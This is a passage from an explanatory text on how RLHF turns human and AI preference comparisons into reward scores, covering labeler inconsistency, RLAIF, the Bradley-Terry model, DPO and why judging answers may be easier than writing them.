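People can also disagree because they have no opinion until someone asks for one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people's answers on political issues hardly matched those they had given months earlier. Many apparently had no stable view and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

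Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers *non-attitudes*, and argue that a developer should separate them from three other kinds of response. A person forms a *constructed preference* on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, so it may change with the wording or the order of the answers. A *measurement artifact* comes from the task itself, as when one labeler reads "helpful" as informative and another reads it as emotionally supportive. A *genuine preference* stays fairly stable across time and wording.

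Retesting labelers helps to find non-attitudes, but it doesn't reveal that labelers interpret "helpful" in two different ways, because each may apply their own interpretation consistently. Personalizing the model would be the wrong response to this disagreement too. The developer should first clarify the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing datasets. This changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would flip some close votes, but such a large shift in the average suggests that the inconsistent raters also leaned in a particular direction.

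This evidence includes absolute ratings, so it doesn't show that 18.6% of comparisons would change. Ghafouri and colleagues say that choosing between two concrete answers can be more direct than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their concern is strongest for questions about harm, politics or emotional support. They also accept that an unstable preference can be useful. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they weakly prefer A, and a developer can reasonably train on that preference.

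### More than one acceptable answer

A forced choice also hides cases where people would be happy with either answer. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts on subjects where culture, religion or region might matter. Three people judged each prompt's three answers, marking each answer as acceptable or not instead of picking the best. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority.

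One of their examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. A Malaysian could reasonably accept either date. If labelers have to choose and most prefer 1957, a reward model learns to score 1963 lower, and we can't tell from the score alone whether 1963 is a mistake or another good answer.

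The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support, so the 79% mostly reflects how lenient the participants were. The case for distinct viewpoints rests on participants' written reasons, which Chua and colleagues say often drew on coherent local or practical considerations. None of this undermines the finding that labelers who are forced to choose between answers may reject one they think is good.

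### Models as labelers

A model can also make the comparisons. Lambert traces this practice to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic wrote a *constitution*, a list of principles for the assistant to follow. It then showed a language model a prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and one of the principles, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. With early models, developers could take the model's choice to be whichever token, "A" or "B", it gave the higher probability. Developers now more often have the model explain its reasoning before it chooses. The rest of the process is the same as in ordinary RLHF. The general name for training with a model's comparisons is *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF.

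UltraFeedback, from 2023, was the first prominent open dataset of this kind. GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt, and developers turned these absolute ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one chosen at random. The Allen Institute used a similar procedure for Tülu 3, with GPT-4o as the judge.

Developers can also make preference pairs without having the answers judged. In one method Lambert describes, a model is asked to write a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", and then writes another without being told about the rule. The first poem becomes the preferred answer to the prompt with the rule. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, the Allen Institute took preferred answers from a large Qwen 3 model and rejected answers from a much smaller one. The larger model will sometimes write the worse answer, but the method only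 needs its answers to be better on the whole.

Cost is the most obvious reason to use models. Lambert estimates that a judgement by a model costs less than one cent, so a developer can buy at least a hundred of them for the price of one human comparison. This has let many people who couldn't have paid for human labels run RLHF experiments.

Lambert describes human data as having high noise and low bias, and model data as having low noise and high bias. If people make unrelated mistakes, these tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A model that prefers a certain style will favour it consistently, so collecting more of its choices doesn't remove the bias. GPT-4, for example, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. People also share some biases, such as favouring longer answers, so human data has "low bias" only relative to model data.

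### How closely models match people

A model can match people's average judgment more closely than an individual typically does. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions. For this test, 468 Prolific workers scored 900 answers, with about five workers scoring each. The researchers measured agreement with alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.583 between o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and the workers' average score, and 0.320 between an individual worker and the average of the others. The researchers also reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to agree with o3.

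This result came from scores and might not hold for comparisons. But it fits Lambert's description, because a consistent judge will usually be closer to an average than a noisy individual is. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2022 work, the largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the labelers' choices did. Training on many people's choices presumably averaged out some of their individual errors.

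Matching an average is less useful for predicting what one particular user wants. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models on 291 pairs where the user had called one answer much better. A language model judge that could see the facts about the user picked the user's choice 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Both chose the personalized answer considerably more often than users did. Using other participants' choices to learn how to weigh features of the answers raised accuracy to 72.8%, so the users' choices contained a pattern that the general-purpose judge had missed.

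### What people still label

Lambert reports that some early studies found model comparisons could replace human ones entirely, especially when they tested only chat. Later studies with broader tests found that a mixture worked best, with a program sending the harder pairs to people and most of the others to a model. The money for human judgement then goes to the pairs where it is most likely to change the result. But the program has to recognise the hard pairs, and it may miss those that the model judges wrongly with high confidence.

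Nvidia has used such a mixture in several of its models, combining human comparisons from Scale AI with feedback from language models. Developers also still pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models, and take this as a sign that specialists' labels remain valuable. This evidence is indirect, since a company may also hire people to check its automatic judges. Lambert says that companies see human data as a major advantage over their competitors, but that nobody has established which kinds of task it is better for.

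## How do choices between answers become a score?

A comparison records only which answer a labeler chose, but a reward model has to give each answer a number. Psychologists worked out how to turn choices into numbers long before language models existed. Their method relies on people choosing inconsistently.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples more than once doesn't always prefer the same one. Thurstone inferred that how good a sample seems to a person varies from one judgement to the next, and that the person chooses whichever sample seems better at the time.

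These fluctuations rarely reverse the choice when one sample usually seems much better than the other, but they often do when the samples are close, so we can estimate the distance between two samples from how often each is chosen. In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, the perceived quality of each sample fluctuates independently, following a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. If we use that standard deviation as the unit, a sample that wins 76% of comparisons lies one unit above the other, and a sample that wins 92% lies two units above. If a sample wins every time, we can tell only that the distance is large.

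Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law of comparative judgement applies best when one person judges each pair several hundred times. Developers often have one to five judgements of a pair, each from a different person, so they have to pool people's choices and rely on the reward model to learn from similar answers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Others had found it independently. According to Bradley (*Paired Comparisons*, 1982), Ernst Zermelo seems to have been the first, in a 1929 paper on chess competitions.

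In the *Bradley-Terry model*, every item has a positive worth, and the probability that people choose A over B is A's worth divided by the sum of the two. An item worth 3 beats an item worth 1 three times out of four. Reward models use the logarithm of the worth as the score, *r*, which gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The *sigmoid* function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above the other answer's.

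Thurstone's law has the same structure but uses the normal distribution where Bradley and Terry use the logistic. Bradley reports that the two give very similar results, and prefers his own because it has more extensions. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) adds another reason to choose it by proving that it is the simplest model of paired comparisons under certain plausible constraints. Neither argument shows that people's judgements follow the logistic curve.

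The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Bradley applies it to a taste test in which people made 372 comparisons between four versions of a product, but nobody compared the third version with the fourth. People had compared both with the first and second versions, and from those results he estimates the four versions' worths as 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. The third version should therefore beat the fourth about 62% of the time. A reward model needs to do something similar for answers that nobody has compared with anything, so it calculates the score from the text of the prompt and answer.

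### The loss on one choice

Suppose a reward model gives three bear stories, A, B and C, the scores 2, 1 and 0. The gap between A and B is 1, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose A over B 73% of the time. The gap between A and C is 2, so it predicts that a labeler will choose A over C 88% of the time.

When a labeler chooses, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

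As in supervised finetuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Training then pushes the chosen story's score up and the other's down by equal amounts, in proportion to one minus that probability.

| Labeler's choice | Probability the model gave it | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 0.31 | A up 0.27, B down 0.27 |
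| B over A | 27% | 1.31 | B up 0.73, A down 0.73 |
| A over C | 88% | 0.13 | A up 0.12, C down 0.12 |
| C over A | 12% | 2.13 | C up 0.88, A down 0.88 |

If each step moves the scores by a tenth of the push, choosing A over B raises A from 2 to 2.03 and lowers B from 1 to 0.97. Choosing B instead changes the scores more, lowering A to 1.93 and raising B to 1.07, because that choice was less expected.

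Now suppose 100 labelers judge A and B, and 73 of them choose A. The 73 small pushes to widen the gap cancel the 27 large pushes to narrow it, so the gap stays at 1. If more than 73 had chosen A, the gap would grow. Training therefore settles on the gap that matches how often people choose each story, as in Thurstone's law. The average loss is still 0.58, because the model can't predict which labelers will choose B.

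In a real reward model, training on one comparison changes the network's parameters, which also changes the scores of other answers, especially similar ones.

### Why only differences matter

Training on comparisons doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding 100 to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and therefore the probabilities and losses too. Thurstone's scale also had no fixed zero, and he suggested taking one of the samples as zero. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores of InstructGPT's reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. A score could then be read relative to the demonstrations. If the demonstration for a prompt scores exactly 0, an answer that scores 1 should beat it 73% of the time.

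Labelers also compare only answers to the same prompt. If the reward model scored every bear story five points higher and every other answer the same, the loss would not change. So we can't tell from the comparisons alone whether a good story deserves a higher score than a good email. Touvron and colleagues checked this indirectly for Llama 2 by having three people rate each answer from 1 to 7. The reward models' scores matched the ratings well overall, so they were at least roughly comparable across prompts, though the loss doesn't guarantee this.

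The gap between two answers' scores also doesn't show whether both answers are bad. This matters for safety, so Meta added a second loss to train its safety reward model to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. The share of unsafe answers that the model flagged at a fixed threshold rose from 73% to 90%, while its accuracy on comparisons rose by less than a percentage point.

The gap between two scores also measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, which can differ from how much better that answer is. Suppose two stories are identical except for a spelling mistake in one. If nearly every labeler notices the mistake and chooses the other story, the gap should be large even though the mistake is trivial.

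### Keeping a ranking together

OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each answer appeared in several comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through it. In a ranking of nine, each answer could contribute to eight separate updates, which has much the same effect as training on it eight times. The model can then learn to recognise particular answers, which doesn't help it judge new ones.

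Ouyang and colleagues solved this by treating all the comparisons from one ranking as a single training item. The model scores each of the nine answers once, and the loss is averaged over all 36 pairs of scores. This stopped the overfitting and made the model more accurate on comparisons it hadn't seen, though they don't say by how much. It also saved computation, because the model no longer had to process an answer again for every pair it appeared in.

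Averaging also gives each prompt equal weight. Otherwise, a ranking of nine answers would count six times as much as a ranking of four, because it contains 36 pairs instead of six.

Even with this change, OpenAI could make only one pass through the data, because further passes quickly led to overfitting. The SFT models improved over 16 passes by labelers' ratings, so a schedule that works for demonstrations can work poorly for comparisons. OpenAI used its 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable and it would have made reinforcement learning much more expensive.

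### A margin for strong preferences

The standard loss treats "significantly better" and "negligibly better" as the same choice. To use the difference, Meta subtracted a *margin*, *m*, from the gap:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins. The larger set was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest choice. The smaller set ran from 1 down to 0.

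Suppose a labeler calls story A significantly better than story B, and their scores are again 2 and 1. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31 and the push on each score is 0.27. With a margin of 3, the loss treats A's lead of 1 as a deficit of 2. The loss rises to 2.13 and the push to 0.88, so training keeps widening the gap long after the model ranks the two stories correctly.

Touvron and colleagues tested the margins on the helpfulness reward model. The table shows how often the model scored the labeler's chosen answer above the rejected one.

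| Strength of preference | No margin | Smaller margins | Larger margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All comparisons | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains are small, and the larger margins slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes. Touvron and colleagues warn that this could affect the next stage of training, because algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. With a margin, strong preferences also directly widen the gap between scores, so we can no longer use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert that gap into a choice frequency.

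### Accuracy falls as the answers get closer

Meta's final reward models were far more accurate when labelers had a strong preference. Each row in this table shows one model's results on held-out comparisons of the kind it was made for.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
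| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

The safety model almost always picked the safer answer when the difference was obvious, but did little better than guessing when labelers were unsure. Its overall accuracy was lower than its accuracy on "slightly better" pairs, so labelers must have been unsure about a large share of the test pairs.

Some of this decline comes from the labelers. If people choose one answer only 55% of the time, even a model that knows the majority's preference for every pair can't do better than that. Touvron and colleagues report that labelers also agreed with each other less often on similar answers, so we can't tell from the low figures how much of the difficulty comes from the reward model and how much from the labels. For comparison, GPT-4 chose the labelers' preferred answer 58.1% of the time on the safety test and 58.6% on the helpfulness test,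 without training on Meta's comparisons.

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on answers that clearly differ in quality matters most for improving the assistant. This is reasonable while the assistant still writes some clearly bad answers, but less so once most of its answers are similar in quality.

### When one scale doesn't fit

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per answer is enough to explain people's choices. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and people could have an unrelated preference for each pair, but nine scores have to account for all 36. For the scores to fit, people's choices need more than a consistent order. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores fit only if people also choose A over C 88% of the time.

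Bradley says that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer tests well. When it didn't, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have affected people's choices whenever those items were compared. A refusal among several attempts to answer a request could have a similar effect.

Both Thurstone's simplest law and the Bradley-Terry model also assume independent errors. Thurstone described two ways this assumption can fail. Someone in a generous mood may see more quality than usual in both samples, and an unusually good sample can make the one next to it look worse. Pairs from the same ranking share errors too. Labelers who rank answers also can't put A above B, B above C and C above A, so we can't tell from InstructGPT's data how often they would have contradicted themselves if they had judged each pair separately.

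Pooling different people's choices can hide a real disagreement. Thurstone thought pooling was safe for practical purposes unless prejudices for or against some feature of the samples split the group. Bradley gives an example from his 1952 paper with Terry, in which two judges tasted pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times.

| Diet | Times chosen by judge 1 | Times chosen by judge 2 | Total |
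|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The totals show no clear difference between the diets, but the first judge disliked the diet that the second liked best. When the model is fitted to each judge separately, it predicts a 90% chance that the first will choose diet 2 over diet 1 and a 36% chance that the second will. When it is fitted to their pooled choices, it predicts 63%, which is far from either judge's figure.

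Disagreement among labelers can also produce majority preferences that no set of scores can represent. Suppose three labelers rank a short answer, a friendly answer and a thorough answer as follows.

| Labeler | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Friendly | Thorough |
| 2 | Friendly | Thorough | Short |
| 3 | Thorough | Short | Friendly |

Each labeler's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle. Two of the three labelers prefer the short answer to the friendly one, two prefer the friendly answer to the thorough one, and two prefer the thorough answer to the short one. So whichever answer gets the highest score, two labelers prefer another answer to it.

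With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when it gives all three answers the same score, as it would if the labelers chose at random. The result also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If nobody compares the short answer with the thorough one, the model predicts from the other two comparisons that people will choose the short answer over the thorough one 80% of the time, although two of the three labelers prefer the thorough one.

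In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a study of why reinforcement learning helps in finetuning, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) say that the Bradley-Terry model isn't a reasonable assumption for choices pooled across different people, though they use it for most of their analysis. The model can be useful even if it isn't strictly true, since InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of new labelers nearly as well as those of the labelers they had learned from.

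### From score to assistant

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT with RLHF, the quantity it tried to raise was

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the probability that the current assistant gives to the answer, and π with the subscript SFT is the probability that the SFT model gives to it. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and OpenAI set its strength, β, to 0.02. If an answer scores 1.5 and the assistant has become 22,000 times as likely as the SFT model to write it, the logarithm is about 10 and the penalty is 0.2, which leaves 1.3.

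DPO skips the separate reward model by working backwards from this trade-off. For any given scores, the best possible assistant multiplies the SFT model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. We can turn this around and calculate the scores from the assistant's probabilities. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the assistant is than the SFT model to write it, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Only differences matter, so the constant cancels and the loss on a comparison becomes

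$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the assistant's own probabilities in place of the scores. When training starts, the assistant is identical to the SFT model, so every implied score is 0 and every prediction is 50%. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the chosen answer about 150 times as likely and the rejected answer about 150 times less likely. The implied scores are then about 0.5 and −0.5, so the gap is 1 and the loss is 0.31, as for stories A and B. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

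DPO can train on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling new answers, which makes it simpler to run than RLHF. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods reach the same result under ideal conditions, one of which is that the reward model and the assistant can represent exactly the same set of scores. But in the practical comparisons they review, training a reward model first and then sampling new answers consistently works better. They think the most likely reason is that, for many tasks, judging answers is easier to learn than writing them.

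## Why is it easier to judge an answer than to write one?

Swamy and colleagues were writing about what models can learn, but developers make a similar claim about people when they explain why they collect comparisons. In *State of GPT* (2023), a talk at a Microsoft conference, Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, asked his audience to imagine being a contractor who has to write a haiku about paperclips. Many people would be bad at this but could still tell which of several haiku they liked best. He made the same point about the average labeler in a post on X, *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024).

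Here are two invented haiku about a paperclip. The first is "It sits on my desk. / It holds my pages in place. / Paperclips are good." The second is "The lease has ended. / One small clip still holds the page / with both of our names." Most readers will probably choose the second within a few seconds, and many would need far longer to write something as good.

The difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one is called the *generation-verification gap*. Karpathy offered it as one possible reason why RLHF improves on supervised finetuning, and said that researchers had not agreed on an explanation. He also said that comparing answers to a single prompt can still take people hours when the answers are computer programs.

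The gap between judging and writing could arise in at least four ways. A writer has to search a huge number of possible answers, while a judge inspects a few. People recognise things they can't recall. Judging may take less skill than writing. And people may differ more in how well they write than in which answer they choose.

### Searching for an answer or inspecting a few

Suppose someone writes a 12-word haiku using only a thousand common English words. There are 10³⁶ possible sequences, and nearly all of them are nonsense. A labeler who compares two such haiku reads only 24 words.

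Knowing English lets a writer rule out almost all combinations of words without trying them. The writer still has to draft lines, reject most of them and try again. Each rejection is a judgement, so this kind of writing includes judging lines as well as coming up with them.

The difference in difficulty between writing an answer and judging one is largest when a fixed rule determines whether the answer is right. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. This is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses sudoku, where solving the puzzle means trying many numbers but checking a finished grid is trivial. There is no such rule for haiku, so a labeler with only a few to compare may still not know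 which is better.

When labelers compare answers, the model writes the answers for them, which helps only if some are good. If one in five of the model's haiku is good, a set of four has a 59% chance of containing at least one good haiku, and a set of nine has an 87% chance. If only one in a thousand is good, the chance for a set of nine is below 1%. The labeler will then nearly always be choosing the least bad haiku, and a person who can write a good one will contribute more.

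A model can easily produce new drafts, but a person who has found one way to do a task may not explore much further. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) considered having contractors write several summaries of each book, to make better use of the time spent reading it. They found it difficult to get summaries that were truly distinct.

### Recognising what you can't recall

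In a 1967 experiment on recognition, Roger Shepard showed people about 600 pictures, then showed them pairs with one picture they had seen and one they hadn't. They picked the familiar picture about 97% of the time, though nobody could have listed all 600 from memory.

Recognition can also be poor when the details matter. In 1979, Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams asked Americans to draw a one-cent coin from memory, and most left out or misplaced several of its features. When the researchers showed people 15 drawings of the coin, only one of them correct, fewer than half picked the right one. This is much better than guessing, but they had handled the coin all their lives.

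Recall can even work better than recognition. In experiments that Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson published in 1973, people learned words paired with cue words. They later failed to recognise many of the learned words when shown them without the cues, but could recall them when given the original cues.

These experiments apply only by analogy, because a labeler judging a new haiku isn't remembering it. They are most relevant to judging facts. Someone who can't recall who wrote *Middlemarch* may know at once that "George Eliot" is right. But familiarity can also mislead. A labeler who has heard of Sydney far more often than Canberra may feel that an answer giving Sydney as Australia's capital is right. None of these experiments measured how much recognition helps people judge new text, so we don't know how much of the gap it explains.

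### Judging work you couldn't do yourself

Touvron and colleagues made a stronger claim about skill when they explained why RLHF had worked so well for Llama 2. Many of the team had at first preferred demonstrations, because a written answer gives the model more to learn from than a choice between answers does. They came to think that a model trained to imitate its annotators can't write better than the most skilled of them. But people can give useful feedback on answers they couldn't have written, just as someone who can't paint can still judge a painting. Training on comparisons could therefore make a model write better than any of its annotators.

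The claim that judging answers is easier than writing them rests mostly on argument. Touvron and colleagues "posit" that RLHF gives language models their superior writing ability, and cite studies in which models outperformed human annotators. One of these, by Gilardi and colleagues, tested how well ChatGPT sorted texts into categories, which has little to do with writing. Meta's informal comparison of the SFT model's writing with the annotators' didn't test whether the annotators could reliably judge answers that were better than their own.

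Annotators' skill is only a loose limit on a model that learns from their demonstrations. One annotator may write good verse and another may explain tax law well, and a model that learns from both could do better across the two tasks than either person. The model also has knowledge from pretraining that no single annotator has. The argument for this limit is stronger when applied to one skill at a time. If none of the annotators can write a decent sonnet, their demonstrations won't contain one, but the model may occasionally write one that they recognise as good.

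Christiano and colleagues' simulated backflip is a clearer case, but an unusually favourable one, because anyone watching could see whether the robot had flipped and landed upright. Judging an answer about tax law takes some knowledge of tax law, just as judging Nvidia's programming answers took programming experience. A judge may need less skill than a writer, but how much less depends on the task.

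### Do people choose more consistently than they write?

Suppose four labelers write answers and one of them always rushes. A model that imitates all four will write a rushed answer about a quarter of the time. If the same four people instead compare a careful answer with a rushed one, the labeler who rushes may well choose the careful answer, since choosing it takes no more effort than choosing the other. If so, all four choices train the reward model to prefer the careful answer, even though one of the labelers would have written a rushed one.

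Touvron and colleagues give much the same account. They say that even proficient annotators vary a lot in how they write, and that a finetuned model learns this variety, including the poorly written answers. They think people are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two answers, so a reward model quickly learns to give the poor ones low scores. They support this with a chart in which the worst answers gradually disappear over successive versions of Llama 2. But the chart shows the result of the whole training process, so it would look much the same if people's choices varied as much as their writing but RLHF used them more effectively.

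People's choices between answers also vary. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and in one small retest people repeated their own choice 68% of the time. These figures are hard to compare with any measure of writing, because two people almost never write the same answer, even if both write well, while two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time. A fair test would have the same people write and compare answers to the same prompts, and then have experts judge how often each person wrote a bad answer and how often they chose one.

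### How much faster are comparisons?

The best timings come from Wu and colleagues, who trained versions of GPT-3 at OpenAI to summarise whole novels. They divided each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. The same trained labelers wrote demonstrations and made comparisons for individual steps, so differences between groups of people don't distort the timings.

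The table gives their estimates, in minutes, for summaries of passages from the original text.

| | One demonstration | One comparison | Each of three comparisons after one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the passage | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Writing or choosing | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

Wu and colleagues describe comparisons as about twice as fast as demonstrations, excluding reading time, though the estimates in the table imply a ratio of 2.7. Including reading time, each comparison took about 40% less time than a demonstration. When one reading served three comparisons, they were nearly three times as fast as demonstrations.

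Wu and colleagues recorded an even lower time, 1.8 minutes per comparison, when labelers made comparisons in threes. They suggest that labelers were faster because they usually compared three summaries with one another, so they had to read only three summaries for three comparisons, instead of six. The last choice also needs little thought, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C.

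Wu and colleagues report similar results at every level of the book. They say demonstrations generally took 10 to 15 minutes in total, and a set of three comparisons also took 10 to 15 minutes. Reading and summarising a passage took only 6.5 minutes, so the longer times presumably reflect harder steps, where labelers worked from many earlier summaries. At both speeds, a developer gets roughly three comparisons in the time it takes to get one demonstration.

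A comparison also gives the model much less information than a demonstration. Wu and colleagues estimate that a comparison provides less than one bit (the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely), while a demonstration could provide thousands. Whether three comparisons are more useful than one demonstration therefore depends on how well training can use them.

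The timings show that judging was faster than writing for this task. They don't show why, because all four explanations predict that result, or whether a choice made in 90 seconds was right.

Reading limits how much time a comparison can save. On average, labelers took over 12 hours to read a full book and over an hour more to write a summary of it. If a judge also had to read the whole book, choosing between summaries instead of writing one would save less than a tenth of the time. Wu and colleagues avoided the need to read the whole book by having labelers judge each summary only against the text the model had been given, which at the higher levels was a set of earlier summaries.

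This made judging practical but hid some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model's summary called this a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. A labeler who saw only the passage was no more likely than the model to know this.

### When the judge has to redo the work

For some requests, most of the work is finding out what is true, so judging an answer takes almost as much work as writing one. If a user asks when a bridge opened, a writer who doesn't know the date looks it up, and so does a careful labeler. When two answers give different dates, the labeler at least knows there is something to check, but comparing them won't expose a wrong date that they share.

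A long factual answer can be harder to judge than to write, because a writer can leave out anything they aren't sure of, but a judge has to assess whatever the model included. A long argument, such as a proof, can also be harder to judge. The writer can choose an approach they understand, but anyone checking the proof has to follow that approach, and one bad step near the end can invalidate it.

Bugs in programs are a problem for the same reason. Suppose a labeler compares two programs that test for leap years. One treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The other excludes years divisible by 100 unless they are also divisible by 400. Both programs give the right result for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a labeler who tries a few recent years sees no difference. To find the bug, the labeler has to know the full rule, and someone who knows the full rule could have written the program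 in a minute.

Wei says that people can quickly check whether a website like Instagram is working, though a team of engineers would need years to write the code. But this quick check covers only what a visitor can see. An engineer might need weeks to find out whether the site stores passwords safely.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Jan Leike accepts that people are bad at finding bugs but argues that a second language model can help. If the model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. This replaces one hard judgement about a whole program with several easier ones about particular lines. But even if a person confirms every bug the model reports, the program may contain others, which also matter to a labeler choosing between two programs.

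### Why P and NP don't settle it

People often support the claim that judging is easier by citing the P versus NP question in computer science. A problem is in the class *P* if a computer can solve it quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Roughly speaking, a problem is in *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so a computer can check their solutions quickly but can't solve them quickly, though nobody has proved this.

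The analogy with P and NP is suggestive because it makes the gap between finding and checking an answer precise. If P and NP differ, then for some problems no method of finding an answer can be as quick as checking one. For those problems, the extra difficulty would come from the task, not from the people doing it.

NP can't show that judging is easier in general, because it contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes this objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He argues that NP shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy, which he calls a much less impressive claim.

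Poems are not in that group, as far as anyone knows. Gwern's *GPT-2 Preference Learning* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that the question of P and NP is about automating only the kinds of creativity whose results a computer program can quickly verify. Someone would have to write a program that recognises a great symphony before a proof that P equals NP could yield symphonies as good as Mozart's. A reward model is an attempt at such a program, built from people's choices because nobody can write down the rule for what makes a work good.

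Wentworth gives a more ordinary example in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He says choosing a fridge isn't a problem in NP, because he can't write a formula that tells him which fridge would be best by his own long-term values. One commenter replied that nobody has stated the problem precisely enough for a computer to work on, so complexity theory, which is about how much computation a problem takes, doesn't apply to it. This seems right, and the objection applies equally to using the theory to argue that judging a haiku is easy.

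The theory also describes how the work grows in the worst case as problems get larger without limit. It doesn't measure the work of a labeler who has ten minutes to compare two 300-word answers.

Comparing two answers is also different from checking one. Suppose a driver has to visit 50 towns, and two people propose routes. Nobody knows a quick general method for confirming that either route is the shortest possible, but anyone can add up the distances and see which is shorter. Labelers who compare answers have the easier of these jobs, because they don't have to decide whether an answer is correct or whether a better one exists.

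### Christiano and Wentworth on checking other people's work

Wentworth was mainly arguing against Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, who has often said that verification is easier than generation. They were arguing about whether people can safely hand AI safety research over to AI systems and check the results. The same question arises whenever a labeler judges an answer they didn't write.

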